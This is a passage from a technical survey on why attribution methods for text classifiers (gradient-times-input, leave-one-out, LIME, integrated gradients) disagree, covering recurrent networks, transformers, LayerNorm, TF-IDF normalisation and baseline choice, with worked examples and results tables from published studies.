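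The study compared each word's gradient score (the absolute value of gradient-times-input, computed from one-hot vectors) with the size of the change in the predicted probabilities after removing that word.

Gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other more closely than attention agreed with either. On average, their tau was more than 0.2 higher than the tau between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than the tau between attention and gradients. SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, was an exception.

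These differences allow a rough estimate of how well gradients and leave-one-out agree. Across the 12 datasets, tau averages 0.32 between attention and gradients and 0.29 between attention and leave-one-out. Adding the reported differences to these averages gives about 0.57 from one and just over 0.49 from the other. At a tau of 0.5 to 0.6, the two scores put 75% to 80% of word pairs in the same order.

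Several choices in the experiment could have affected this figure. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, because they wanted to know how the output would change if the attention to each word stayed the same. But removing a word changes the attention to the others, so leave-one-out scores include an effect that their gradients exclude.

Taking absolute values of the scores can hide the resulting errors. In the one-layer attention classifier discussed earlier, freezing the attention gave a word's score the wrong sign but almost the right size, so the two scores would seem to agree if their signs were dropped.

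Other choices probably lowered tau. The leave-one-out scores are changes in probability, so the sigmoid distorts the comparison between words that raise the probability and words that lower it. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise to tau. Their IMDB reviews average 179 words, most of which probably matter little to the prediction, so the scores may agree better on the important words than they do across all words, where tau is 0.5 to 0.6.

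Jain and Wallace also replaced the LSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word's vector separately. Average tau between attention and gradients rose from 0.32 to 0.69, and tau between attention and leave-one-out rose by about 0.375. A word's gradient score in such a network is the product of its attention weight, its own contribution and a factor shared by the whole text, if attention is frozen and there are no bias terms, so some correlation with attention is built in. In an LSTM, a word also affects the vectors at other positions, so its score also depends on the attention on those positions.

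These results don't show whether gradients and leave-one-out also agreed better with each other in the simpler network. They might be expected to, because without recurrence and its gates, only the attention layer, the sigmoid and any effect of bias terms would make the two scores differ.

### LIME on news articles

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including gradient-times-input and LIME, on a recurrent network. They trained an LSTM with 256 units to sort short texts from AG News into four topics, and it reached 90.67% accuracy. They explained its predictions for all 7,600 test texts, using 500 perturbed copies per text for LIME and Kernel SHAP.

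Spearman's rank correlation between LIME and the other methods, including gradient-times-input, was about 0.4 to 0.6. For Kernel SHAP, it was only 0.2 to 0.4. The gradient methods agreed more closely with one another than with either perturbation method.

LIME seems to agree less with gradient methods here than leave-one-out does in Jain and Wallace's study. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.5 to 0.6 corresponds to a Spearman coefficient of about 0.7 to 0.8. In theory, LIME should agree less because it removes many words at once, so its scores depend more on interactions between words. But the size of the gap is uncertain because the networks differed and Jain and Wallace used absolute scores.

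Some of the disagreement could be sampling noise. Krishna and colleagues chose 500 copies because adding more barely changed the scores, as measured by the Euclidean distance between successive sets. This distance depends mostly on the large scores, but Spearman's coefficient also changes when words with scores near zero swap ranks.

The texts averaged about 44 words, and Krishna and colleagues also compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. They measured rank agreement, the fraction of these words that appear in the same position in two methods' lists. It was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which they interpret as disagreement on over 90% of the top words.

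That interpretation is too strong, because rank agreement can be zero for nearly identical lists. Suppose one method ranks a new word first, followed by the other method's top ten in their original order. The methods' top-11 lists share 10 words, but none has the same position in both, so rank agreement is zero. Feature agreement, which ignores position, is 0.91.

### Longer texts

*Many Faces of Feature Importance* (2019) compares the top words from LIME, SHAP and measures built into the models. The methods agreed less on an LSTM with attention than on two simpler classifiers, a linear support vector machine and a set of boosted decision trees. On the LSTM, LIME and SHAP agreed least of all. In most comparisons, agreement also fell as texts became longer.

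Part of that decline is due to chance, because lists of a fixed number of top words overlap less in longer texts even when the rankings are random. A fair test of the effect of length would subtract this chance overlap or compare the same fraction of each text's words.

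## Does agreement fall with depth and in transformers?

Attribution methods agree much less in the transformers tested so far than in recurrent classifiers. On film reviews, Kendall's tau between LIME and integrated gradients is 0.65 in a recurrent network but only 0.11 in DistilBERT, a small transformer. It is less clear that depth, the number of layers, causes the drop, because DistilBERT also differs from the recurrent network in its attention, its pretraining and the way it splits words.

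### Shattered gradients

The gradient of a deep ReLU network can change much faster than its output. Suppose the output changes as follows when a word's vector shrinks by the factor $m$:

$$h(m) = m + 0.01\sin(200m).$$

The sine term never moves the output by more than 0.01, so the curve looks like a straight line and the leave-one-out score is 0.99. But the slope is $1+2\cos(200m)$, which swings between −1 and 3. At the intact text it is 1.97, so gradient-times-input is about twice the leave-one-out score. At $m=0.99$ the slope is −0.99, which has the wrong sign.

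Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, show that depth makes gradients vary erratically between nearby inputs in networks with random weights. Their simplest networks take one number as input, output another, and have 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input gave almost no information about the gradient at the next.

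A ReLU network's gradient is a sum over all paths of active units from input to output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the units in a layer, and that any two inputs have a quarter of the units active in common. Half of the units active for one input are then active for the other, so the two inputs share only $1/2^L$ of their active paths after $L$ layers. Different paths have unrelated random weights, so the correlation between the two gradients is also $1/2^L$, or about 0.001 at ten layers.

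Residual connections slow this decay. They add a layer's input to its output, so part of the gradient bypasses the ReLU. Each layer then multiplies the gradient's variance by $1+1=2$ and the covariance between the gradients at two inputs by $1+\tfrac12=\tfrac32$. The correlation after $L$ layers is $(3/4)^L$, or 0.056 at ten layers.

Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using its mean and variance over many inputs, shatters the gradient further in a deep network without residual connections. Many units in such a network would otherwise be always on or always off, and a unit that is always on is effectively linear. Batch normalisation makes most units switch on for about half of the inputs. In a residual network, it instead slows the decay in correlation to roughly $1/(\beta\sqrt L)$, where $\beta$ scales what each layer adds. With 100 layers, the predicted correlation is 0.1 for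 $\beta=1$ and 0.7 for $\beta=0.1$.

These results apply to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The results also come from comparing pairs of distinct inputs, whereas a text with one word missing shares most of its active paths with the original. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence from a trained network in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*. When they fed consecutive video frames of a weightlifter to VGG-16, an image classifier without residual connections, the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much more quickly than the score itself.

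Shattering should harm gradient-times-input more than integrated gradients, because averaging over a path smooths out rapid fluctuations. Samek and colleagues recommend such averaging for this reason. Transformers have residual connections, so the $1/2^L$ formula would greatly overstate shattering in them.

### What LayerNorm and attention do to the scores

Transformers use LayerNorm instead of batch normalisation. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so (3, 1) becomes (1, −1). Scaling (3, 1) down, for example to (1.5, 0.5), leaves the result at (1, −1) until the vector reaches zero, when the result becomes (0, 0).

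If a word's vector goes straight into a LayerNorm, the output stays constant as the vector shrinks and changes only when the vector is almost zero. Gradient-times-input is therefore close to zero however much the word matters, while leave-one-out measures the whole change. This extreme case of saturation can occur with only one layer.

DistilBERT adds a position vector to each word's vector before its first LayerNorm. The word vector's score can then be large, but the position vector's score cancels it almost exactly. Scoring the vectors after the first LayerNorm avoids this cancellation, though later LayerNorms still distort the scores.

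Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, give a general formula. If $R_{\text{out}}$ is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores after a LayerNorm, the sum before it is

$$R_{\text{in}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}(x)}\,R_{\text{out}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Almost nothing is left of the total. Attention also changes the total, because the tokens affect both the attention weights and the content that these weights multiply. The product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) has the same problem, with scores that add up to 2 although the output is 1.

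To fix this, they hold the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor constant during the backward pass, then compute gradient-times-input as usual. They tested the method by starting from a text made up of unknown-word tokens and restoring the real tokens, highest score first. The table gives the average probability of the correct class as the tokens are restored.

| Order of restoring tokens | SST-2 (single sentences) | IMDb (full reviews) |
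|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Same, attention held constant | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| Same, LayerNorm's divisor held constant | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Same, both held constant | 0.908 | 0.939 |

LayerNorm accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Unmodified gradient-times-input is still far better than a random order, especially on IMDb, so the ranking can be useful even when the total is distorted. Ali and colleagues didn't correlate the scores with leave-one-out scores.

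You et al. did so for two related methods in BERT, which has 12 layers. Both are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, and they differ mainly in whether they pass scores back through the attention weights or hold these weights constant. Holding them constant raised the average Pearson's $r$ with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.52 on SST, but only from 0.25 to 0.26 on IMDb. In the one-layer example discussed earlier, holding the attention weights constant gave a word the wrong sign. The BERT results suggest that, at least on short texts, doing this usually introduces a smaller error than it removes.

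You et al. changed one layer at a time and found the largest gains in the middle and later layers. They suggest this may be because, when a token's attention scores are large but similar, the attention weights are nearly equal and the local gradient hardly distinguishes the tokens, even though removing one could change the output a lot.

In the same experiment, integrated gradients had almost no correlation with leave-one-out, averaging −0.05 on SST and 0.00 on IMDb. These averages may understate the agreement because You et al. divided each text's scores by their sum, which reverses every sign when the sum is negative. If the sum was negative for only one method, a positive correlation became negative.

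### From a recurrent network to DistilBERT

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compares the two architectures most directly. Its recurrent network is the single-layer bidirectional LSTM with attention that Jain and Wallace had used, and its transformer is DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with six layers. Neely and colleagues trained each model three times on each of five datasets. IMDb consists of film reviews, and SST-2 of single sentences from such reviews. The other three datasets consist of sentence pairs. In MultiNLI and SNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other, and in Quora, it decides whether two questions are duplicates.

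The explanations cover 500 random test texts per dataset, drawn after texts over 240 tokens were dropped from the film-review datasets. LIME used 1,000 masked copies per text, and integrated gradients and DeepLIFT used the padding token as a baseline. The table shows the average tau between pairs of methods.

| Dataset | LIME and integrated gradients: LSTM | DistilBERT | LIME and DeepLIFT: LSTM | DistilBERT | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT: LSTM | DistilBERT |
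|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| SST-2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| MultiNLI | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| SNLI | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Quora | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

A tau of 0.65 means that LIME and integrated gradients put 83% of word pairs in the same order. At a tau of 0.11, they agree on 55%, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

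The study tests integrated gradients but not gradient-times-input, and it has no leave-one-out scores. Gradient-times-input might well do worse, since it is more susceptible to shattered gradients and, in the two-word toy examples, was further from an equally weighted surrogate than integrated gradients was.

In DistilBERT, two gradient-based methods can disagree as much as a gradient-based method and a perturbation-based one. On SST-2, tau between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT is 0.05 in DistilBERT, down from 0.87, and integrated gradients agrees better with LIME than with DeepLIFT. The drop in agreement therefore isn't simply a growing gap between gradient-based and perturbation-based methods.

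Some of the drop in agreement may be estimation error. Grad-SHAP estimates nearly the same average as integrated gradients, but from randomly chosen points. On SST-2, tau between the two is 0.97 in the LSTM and 0.50 in DistilBERT. If two estimates of nearly the same quantity agree only as well as they do in DistilBERT, neither can be expected to match LIME closely. Rapidly changing gradients would have this effect, because an average over a limited number of points would be noisy. Researchers can check for estimation error by testing whether the integrated-gradients scores add up to the difference in output between the text and the baseline, as completeness requires.

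LIME's sampling noise is a less likely explanation for the whole drop, because LIME used 1,000 copies for the LSTM as well.

The follow-up paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), reports the same tau values and adds that Spearman's and Pearson's coefficients gave similar results. It also shows that explanations with a low tau can still look similar to a reader. For one SST-2 sentence, the average tau across all methods was 0.01, yet almost every method highlighted "technically". The 2022 paper mainly argues against using agreement to judge attention-based explanations, whereas the 2021 paper argued against using it to judge explanation methods in general.

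### Do the numbers replicate?

Feldhus, Schwarzenberg and Möller (2021), in *Thermostat*, partly repeated the comparison using BERT instead of DistilBERT. Tau between LIME and integrated gradients was 0.10 on MultiNLI and 0.03 on IMDb for BERT, compared with 0.18 and 0.11 for DistilBERT.

BERT has twice as many layers, but the two studies also calculated tau differently, so depth may not explain the difference. Feldhus and colleagues joined the scores from all texts into one list, while Neely and colleagues calculated tau for each text and averaged the results. In a joint list, most pairs consist of tokens from different texts, so tau also depends on whether the methods agree about which texts have large scores.

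Two studies of the same LSTM architecture report very different levels of agreement. Jukić and colleagues measured a tau of 0.28 between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on IMDb and 0.35 on SST-2, while Neely and colleagues measured 0.73 and 0.87. The studies used different pretrained word vectors and different selections of test texts, but neither difference obviously explains such a large gap. Their results for DistilBERT are close, at 0.13 and 0.14 on IMDb and 0.10 and 0.05 on SST-2. Agreement is lower for DistilBERT than for the LSTM in both studies, but the drop is much larger when measured from Neely and colleagues' LSTM.

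### Keeping hidden states close to their words

Jukić and colleagues raised agreement without changing the number of layers. They suspected that the methods disagree because a network's hidden states, the vectors it computes for each position, become too similar. Each state then represents the whole text more than its own word, which makes it hard to trace importance to individual words.

They tested two penalties during training. Tying penalises the squared distance between each hidden state $h_t$ and the embedding $e_t$ of its word:

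$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-e_t\rVert^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. Conicity penalises the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean of all hidden states in the text, which pushes the states apart without pulling them towards the embeddings.

The table shows Pearson's $r$, averaged over all pairs of four methods: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and a SHAP variant of each. Jukić and colleagues used the two film datasets, a set of sentences labelled subjective or objective, and a set of questions labelled by type.

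| Dataset | LSTM: no penalty | Conicity | Tying | DistilBERT: no penalty | Conicity | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| SST-2 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Questions | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| IMDb | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Tying raised agreement in all eight cases, and conicity raised it in five. In DistilBERT, tying raised agreement, measured by tau, from 0.15–0.18 to 0.24–0.36. F1, a measure of classification accuracy, fell by at most three points on the test sets, partly because Jukić and colleagues selected penalties that kept it within three points on the validation data.

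These gains don't show that gradient-based explanations came to agree more with perturbation-based ones, because the comparison included neither LIME nor leave-one-out. All four methods compared pass information backwards through the network, and some are so closely related that average agreement starts high. In the LSTM without a penalty, for example, DeepLIFT and its SHAP variant agreed perfectly.

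The results show that agreement can vary greatly at a fixed depth. Perfect tying would make each hidden state equal its word's embedding, so the layers in between would have no effect on the prediction. Tying therefore makes a deep network behave more like a shallow one. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a training method that lets developers control how much explanations disagree.

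The model's confidence may also affect agreement. Jukić and colleagues found lower agreement on texts that the model learned easily than on ambiguous ones. The average $r$ was 0.24 for easy texts and 0.36 for ambiguous ones on SST-2, and 0.28 and 0.48 on the subjectivity data. They suggest that easy texts contain so much evidence for their class that small changes hardly affect the prediction, which would be another form of saturation. Tying also made DistilBERT less confident, so some of tying's benefit could come from the lower confidence.

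### Depth or architecture?

Changing the task alone can lower agreement as much as changing the architecture does. Neely and colleagues' LSTM has a single recurrent layer for every task, yet tau between LIME and integrated gradients is at least 0.50 on both film datasets and at most 0.33 on sentence pairs. A pair classifier has to compare words across two sentences, so each word's effect depends more on other words. DistilBERT shows no clear difference between tasks, perhaps because its agreement is low on all of them.

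Attention can cause disagreement even in a shallow network. You et al. trained a small classifier of handwritten digits with one attention layer and no softmax. Pearson's $r$ between integrated gradients and leave-one-out was −0.37. If the network has no bias terms and the baseline is zero, its output is a sum of products of three inputs each, and integrated gradients is exactly one third of gradient-times-input, so gradient-times-input would have the same correlation with leave-one-out. This is only one small image model, but depth can't explain its low agreement.

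DistilBERT also uses subword tokens, so it may split "unpredictable" into several pieces. A classifier may still recognise the word when one piece is missing, so removing each piece separately can have little effect even if the whole word matters. Pretraining could matter too, since DistilBERT was trained on a large body of text before any labelled reviews, whereas in the LSTM only the word vectors were pretrained. None of these studies compares a pretrained transformer with the same network trained from scratch.

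*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) comes closest to testing the effect of depth. It varies the number of layers in classifiers trained on Yelp reviews and SST, and counts violations, cases in which a feature's score has the opposite sign from the feature's actual effect on the prediction. Violations became more common with more layers for almost all explanation methods on both datasets. This is evidence that depth affects whether scores have the correct sign, but not that it affects how well two methods' rankings agree.

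Other evidence is more indirect. Krishna and colleagues suggest, based on tabular data, that disagreement may increase with model complexity, and *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) reports the same impression from one photograph. Complexity in these comparisons isn't the same as depth. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) scores whole layers instead of words. It attributes the mismatch between gradients and ablation in transformers to how gradients flow through the residual stream, which would be an effect of architecture.

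No published experiment appears to vary only the number of layers in a text classifier and measure how well gradient-times-input agrees with leave-one-out or LIME. Such an experiment would take little compute by current standards. One could train transformers with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 layers from scratch on the same reviews, with whole words as tokens and several random seeds. One would then compute gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and leave-one-out on each network's logit, with a word's vector set to zero in every case. LIME would need to remove words the same way and run twice independently on each text, to show how much of its disagreement is sampling noise. The networks should also be compared at similar accuracy and confidence, since deeper ones may be more confident.

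The pattern of results would help to identify the cause:

- If shattered gradients are responsible, agreement between gradient-times-input and leave-one-out should fall steadily as layers are added, and faster without residual connections. Averaging the gradient along the path on which only one word's vector shrinks should restore it.
- If LayerNorm or attention is responsible, agreement should already be low with one layer. It should recover when LayerNorm is removed or when every token receives equal attention.

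Neely and colleagues trained DistilBERT with equal attention as a check, and its accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 87.9% on IMDb and from 84.2% to 82.3% on SST-2, so this is a realistic variant to test. Comparing attributions in that model and the ordinary one would separate the effect of learned attention from that of depth, with pretraining and subword tokens unchanged.

A first measurement of agreement in transformers wouldn't require training any models. The *Thermostat* collection already contains gradient-times-input, occlusion, LIME and integrated-gradients scores for BERT and four other pretrained transformers, on up to four datasets. Correlating the gradient-times-input and occlusion scores would show how well those two methods agree, but wouldn't explain why they agree or disagree.

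## How do input weighting and the choice of baseline change agreement?

Two explanations of a linear classifier can disagree if only one multiplies by the input, or if they replace a removed word with different baselines. These differences come from the methods' settings, so a user can often remove them by matching the settings before comparing scores.

### What the plain gradient measures

In Ancona and colleagues' investment example, the plain gradient ranks the smaller investment first, while gradient-times-input ranks the larger one first. Both rankings are correct because the gradient measures how much an extra dollar in each investment would earn, while gradient-times-input measures how much each existing investment contributes to the forecast. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local score and gradient-times-input a global one. Local scores help find small changes that would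 alter a prediction, and global scores describe the effect of a feature's presence.

The plain gradient also depends on the units. If the larger investment were measured in thousands of dollars, its gradient would rise from 1.05 to 1,050, far above the other investment's 10. Gradient-times-input would still be \$105,000, because the input would fall from 100,000 to 100. Removing the investment would also have the same effect in any unit, so neither gradient-times-input nor removal scores depend on the units.

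In a bag-of-words classifier, a word's gradient measures how the output changes with a small increase in the word's input value. Ross and colleagues found that this gradient can be non-zero even for words that aren't in the text. For those words, it estimates the effect of adding them. Leave-one-out and LIME only remove words, so a fair comparison should exclude absent words.

### Binary, count and TF-IDF inputs

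Multiplying by the input matters more when input values vary more. A bag-of-words classifier may receive a one for every word present, the number of times each word occurs, or a TF-IDF value. Mardaoui and Garreau define the TF-IDF value of word $j$ as

$$\phi_j=\frac{m_jv_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2v_k^2}},\qquad v_j=\log\frac{N+1}{N_j+1}+1.$$

Here $m_j$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts in the collection, and $N_j$ is the number of them that contain the word. The denominator scales every text's vector to a length of 1, a step that scikit-learn's *TfidfTransformer*, a common implementation, includes by default.

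The table shows these inputs for a tiny review that contains "the" four times and "best" and "unpredictable" once each, in a collection of 999 reviews.

| | the | best | unpredictable | boring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing the word | 999 | 199 | 9 | 99 |
| Binary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Count | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| TF-IDF before division by length | 4.00 | 2.61 | 5.61 | 0 |
| TF-IDF | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0 |

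Suppose a linear classifier has a coefficient of 1 for each of these four words. The plain gradient is then 1 for every word, including "boring", which isn't in the review. Gradient-times-input equals the input value, so it ranks "the" first with counts and "unpredictable" first with TF-IDF. With binary inputs, the two methods give the same score to every word in the review. Hechtlinger's bag-of-words network had binary inputs, so its plain gradients equaled gradient-times-input for the words present.

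In practice, a classifier trained on counts learns different coefficients from one trained on TF-IDF values. Without the division by length, a linear classifier on counts could produce the same outputs as one on TF-IDF values if its coefficients were the TF-IDF coefficients multiplied by $v_j$. The two classifiers would have different gradients but the same gradient-times-input scores.

### One deletion changes every other word's value

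Because the TF-IDF vector is divided by its length, deleting one word raises the values of all the others. Suppose a text has two words with values of 4 and 3 before the division. The vector's length is 5, so the classifier receives 0.8 and 0.6. With coefficients of 1 and 3, its output is $0.8+1.8=2.6$. Deleting the first word raises the second word's value from 0.6 to 1, and the output rises to 3.

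| | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Leave-one-out, value set to zero | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Leave-one-out, word deleted and TF-IDF recomputed | −0.4 | 1.6 |

The classifier is linear in the TF-IDF values, but its output isn't linear in which words are present. Write $a_i$ for a word's coefficient times its TF-IDF value, and $\omega_i=\phi_i^2$ for its share of the squared length. In a linear classifier without an intercept, the effect of deletion is

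$$f-\frac{f-a_i}{\sqrt{1-\omega_i}}\approx a_i-\tfrac12\,\omega_i f,$$

where the approximation holds for small $\omega_i$. If all the words in a long text have equal shares, the correction lowers every score by half the average contribution. Rankings and Pearson's $r$ stay the same, although a weakly positive word can get a negative score. If the shares differ, the correction is larger for words with high TF-IDF values and can change the ranking.

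Differentiating through the division doesn't solve the problem. It gives $a_i-\omega_i f$, which doubles the correction for small $\omega_i$. For the two-word text, the scores become −0.86 and 0.86. They add up to zero because scaling both original values by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, as with LayerNorm.

### Where LIME's factor of 1.36 comes from

LIME deletes many words at once, so it changes the remaining values much more. If the deleted words account for a share $H$ of the squared length, every remaining value grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-H}$. This factor is 1.41 when $H$ is one half and 2 when it is three quarters.

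Despite this distortion, Mardaoui and Garreau found a simple approximation for LIME's score in a linear model with coefficients $\lambda_j$:

$$w_j\approx1.36\,\lambda_j\phi_j.$$

The gradient with respect to the TF-IDF value is $\lambda_j$, so LIME's score is about 1.36 times gradient-times-input for every word, and the two agree almost perfectly.

Their derivation assumes that the text has many distinct words, none of which accounts for a large share of the squared length. It also assumes that LIME weights all copies equally, draws enough of them to make sampling noise negligible, and fits all the words instead of selecting a few. In copies that keep word $j$, the deleted words account for about a third of the squared length on average, so the word's value rises by a factor of about $\sqrt{3/2}=1.22$. In copies that keep both $j$ and another given word, the deleted words account for about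 a quarter, so the factor is about $\sqrt{4/3}=1.15$. The regression combines these factors into $3\times1.22-2\times1.15\approx1.36$.

Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a text with 29 distinct words, and its scores closely matched this formula. They found the match surprising because LIME by default gives more weight to copies with few deletions.

Two errors that nearly cancel may explain it. The derivation evaluates the growth factor at the average deleted share instead of averaging the factor, which Mardaoui and Garreau acknowledge gives an underestimate. For a long text whose words have equal shares, the exact averages are 4/3 and 6/5, so the constant should be $3\times\tfrac43-2\times\tfrac65=1.6$. LIME's default weights lower it to about 1.3 because they favor copies with few deletions, where values grow less.

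The formula makes gradient-times-input a cheap substitute for LIME in linear TF-IDF models. Mardaoui and Garreau leave non-linear models to future work.

### Zeroing or deleting a word in an average

Classifiers that average word embeddings have a similar problem, because deleting a word changes how much each remaining word counts. Suppose a classifier averages the word vectors $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and applies a linear layer with weights $w$. Let $a_i=w\cdot x_i$ be word $i$'s contribution before averaging, and let $m$ be the mean of these contributions. The output is $m$ plus a constant.

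Setting the word's vector to zero leaves the divisor at $T$, so the output falls by $a_i/T$, which is also the gradient-times-input score. Deleting the word reduces the divisor to $T-1$, and the output falls by

$$m-\frac{Tm-a_i}{T-1}=\frac{a_i-m}{T-1}.$$

For example, take five words whose contributions have a mean of 1:

| Contribution $a_i$ | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
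| Gradient-times-input, or zeroing | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Deletion | 0.50 | 0.125 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.375 |

Both methods rank the words in the same order, and Pearson's $r$ is 1. But the methods disagree on the signs of the third and fourth words, because deleting a below-average word raises the average even if the word is positive. Taking absolute values reduces Kendall's tau from 1 to 0.2. A study that drops the signs, as Jain and Wallace's did, can therefore report low agreement between methods that rank the words identically. Their classifiers used attention, which takes a weighted average, so a similar effect could have lowered the agreement they reported.

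LIME behaves like deletion in this model. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each, and that its scores for a constant model are zero. Adding the same amount to every word's contribution only adds a constant to the average, so it doesn't change LIME's scores (apart from the effect of copies with no words left). Since LIME treats all words alike, its scores must be proportional to $a_i-m$ if no word repeats. LIME and gradient-times-input then give the same signed ranking, but often different signs.

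In a classifier that sums word vectors instead of averaging them, deleting a word has the same effect as zeroing its vector. If the classifier averages over a fixed number of positions and fills empty ones with padding, deleting a word adds a padding vector, so the score measures the effect of replacing the word with padding.

### What zero means for an embedding

Each way of removing a word implies a different comparison. Zeroing compares the word with the zero vector, and deletion from an average compares it with the other words in the text. A gradient score can use any baseline $b$ if it multiplies the gradient by the difference from that baseline:

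$$a_i=(x_i-b)\cdot\nabla_{x_i}f(x).$$

Ordinary gradient-times-input sets the baseline $b$ to zero. Ancona and colleagues partly justify this choice by noting that an all-zero input produces an output of exactly zero if the network has no bias terms and its activation functions are zero at zero. They report that the output is often near zero even with biases, and call the zero baseline reasonable but arbitrary.

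Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) show in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that input weighting can be arbitrary. They add a constant vector $c$ to every input and subtract its effect from the biases in the first layer. The new network gives the same outputs and gradients as the old one, but gradient-times-input changes by $c\cdot\nabla f$.

They demonstrated this on a handwritten-digit classifier by shifting the pixel range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both gave different explanations after the shift. Integrated gradients with a black-image baseline gave the same explanations as before, because the black image shifted with the data. However, when they added an image of checkered boxes to every input instead of a uniform value, the boxes appeared in the explanations with every integrated-gradients baseline they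 tried.

One could make the same change to a text classifier by adding a fixed vector to every word embedding and adjusting the first layer to compensate. Leave-one-out scores computed by zeroing would also change, because the zero vector would be in a different position relative to the word embeddings. Scores computed by deletion would stay the same. In a linear model, gradient-times-input and zeroing would still agree perfectly, but both could agree less with deletion.

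A new baseline $b$ adds $-b\cdot\nabla_{x_i}f$ to the score of word $i$. If every word has the same gradient, as in the averaging classifier, this amount is the same for every word and the ranking doesn't change. In most networks the gradient differs between words, so the amount differs too, and the ranking can change.

Choosing a replacement according to the word it replaces can change the ranking of words, even in an averaging model. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) offers a choice between a fixed token and a random word of the same part of speech. The random option replaces a positive word with a negative one, so "great" might become "awful". This measures the effect of reversing the word's sentiment, which is usually larger than the effect of removing the word. Neutral words have no sentiment to reverse, so their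 scores don't increase in the same way.

### Masks, padding and averages in transformers

Transformers allow more choices of baseline, and researchers disagree about which is best. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared four baselines for integrated gradients: zero vectors, mask tokens, padding tokens and the average embedding. Their model, based on the transformer RoBERTa, scores how strongly a text expresses agency, the capacity to pursue goals. For each baseline, they removed the words with the highest attribution scores, or kept only those words, and measured how much the model's output changed.

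On all four of their datasets, the choice of baseline made little difference. The mask token was slightly but consistently the worst, and the other three baselines were about equal. Yet the mask token gave the smallest error when they checked whether the scores added up to the change in output, as completeness requires, so a small numerical error doesn't mean that a baseline gives the best ranking. They chose the zero baseline, partly because the model's output was usually lowest with it.

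*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) applies the same criterion, a near-zero baseline output, but favors the mask token. For inputs of 100 tokens, its model's output was 0.07 with an all-mask baseline and 1.12 with an all-padding baseline. For a single token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, so neither baseline was neutral for very short texts. The conflicting preferences suggest that users should measure the baseline output on their own model, at the text lengths they want to explain.

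Training may determine which token can represent missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that models trained to predict each next word have no such token, because they never learn to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information.

The choice of baseline also affects removal scores. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) computed leave-one-out scores for BERT by deleting each word, replacing it with padding, or replacing it with the unknown-word token. On pairs of short sentences, they then deleted up to 20% of the tokens in order of score and averaged the classifier's confidence over these deletions. A lower average means that the top-ranked words were more influential. The average was 0.251 for deletion, 0.280 for padding and 0.374 for the unknown-word token. The classifier and the leave-one-out method were the same in each case,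 so the differences come entirely from how words were removed or replaced in scoring.

When Pham and colleagues instead replaced the top words with BERT's suggestions, the padding scores did best of the three, at 0.324 against 0.333 for deletion. So the best stand-in depended partly on how the test removed words. Deletion also shifts the positions of later words. In an example from *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022), deleting a token changed the attention among the remaining tokens more than replacing it with the unknown-word token did.

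These results suggest using the same baseline for both methods when comparing them. For example, if leave-one-out replaces a word with a mask token, the matching gradient score multiplies the gradient by the word's embedding minus the mask's embedding. If the baselines differ, that difference may cause some of the measured disagreement.

### Centred embeddings in a clinical classifier

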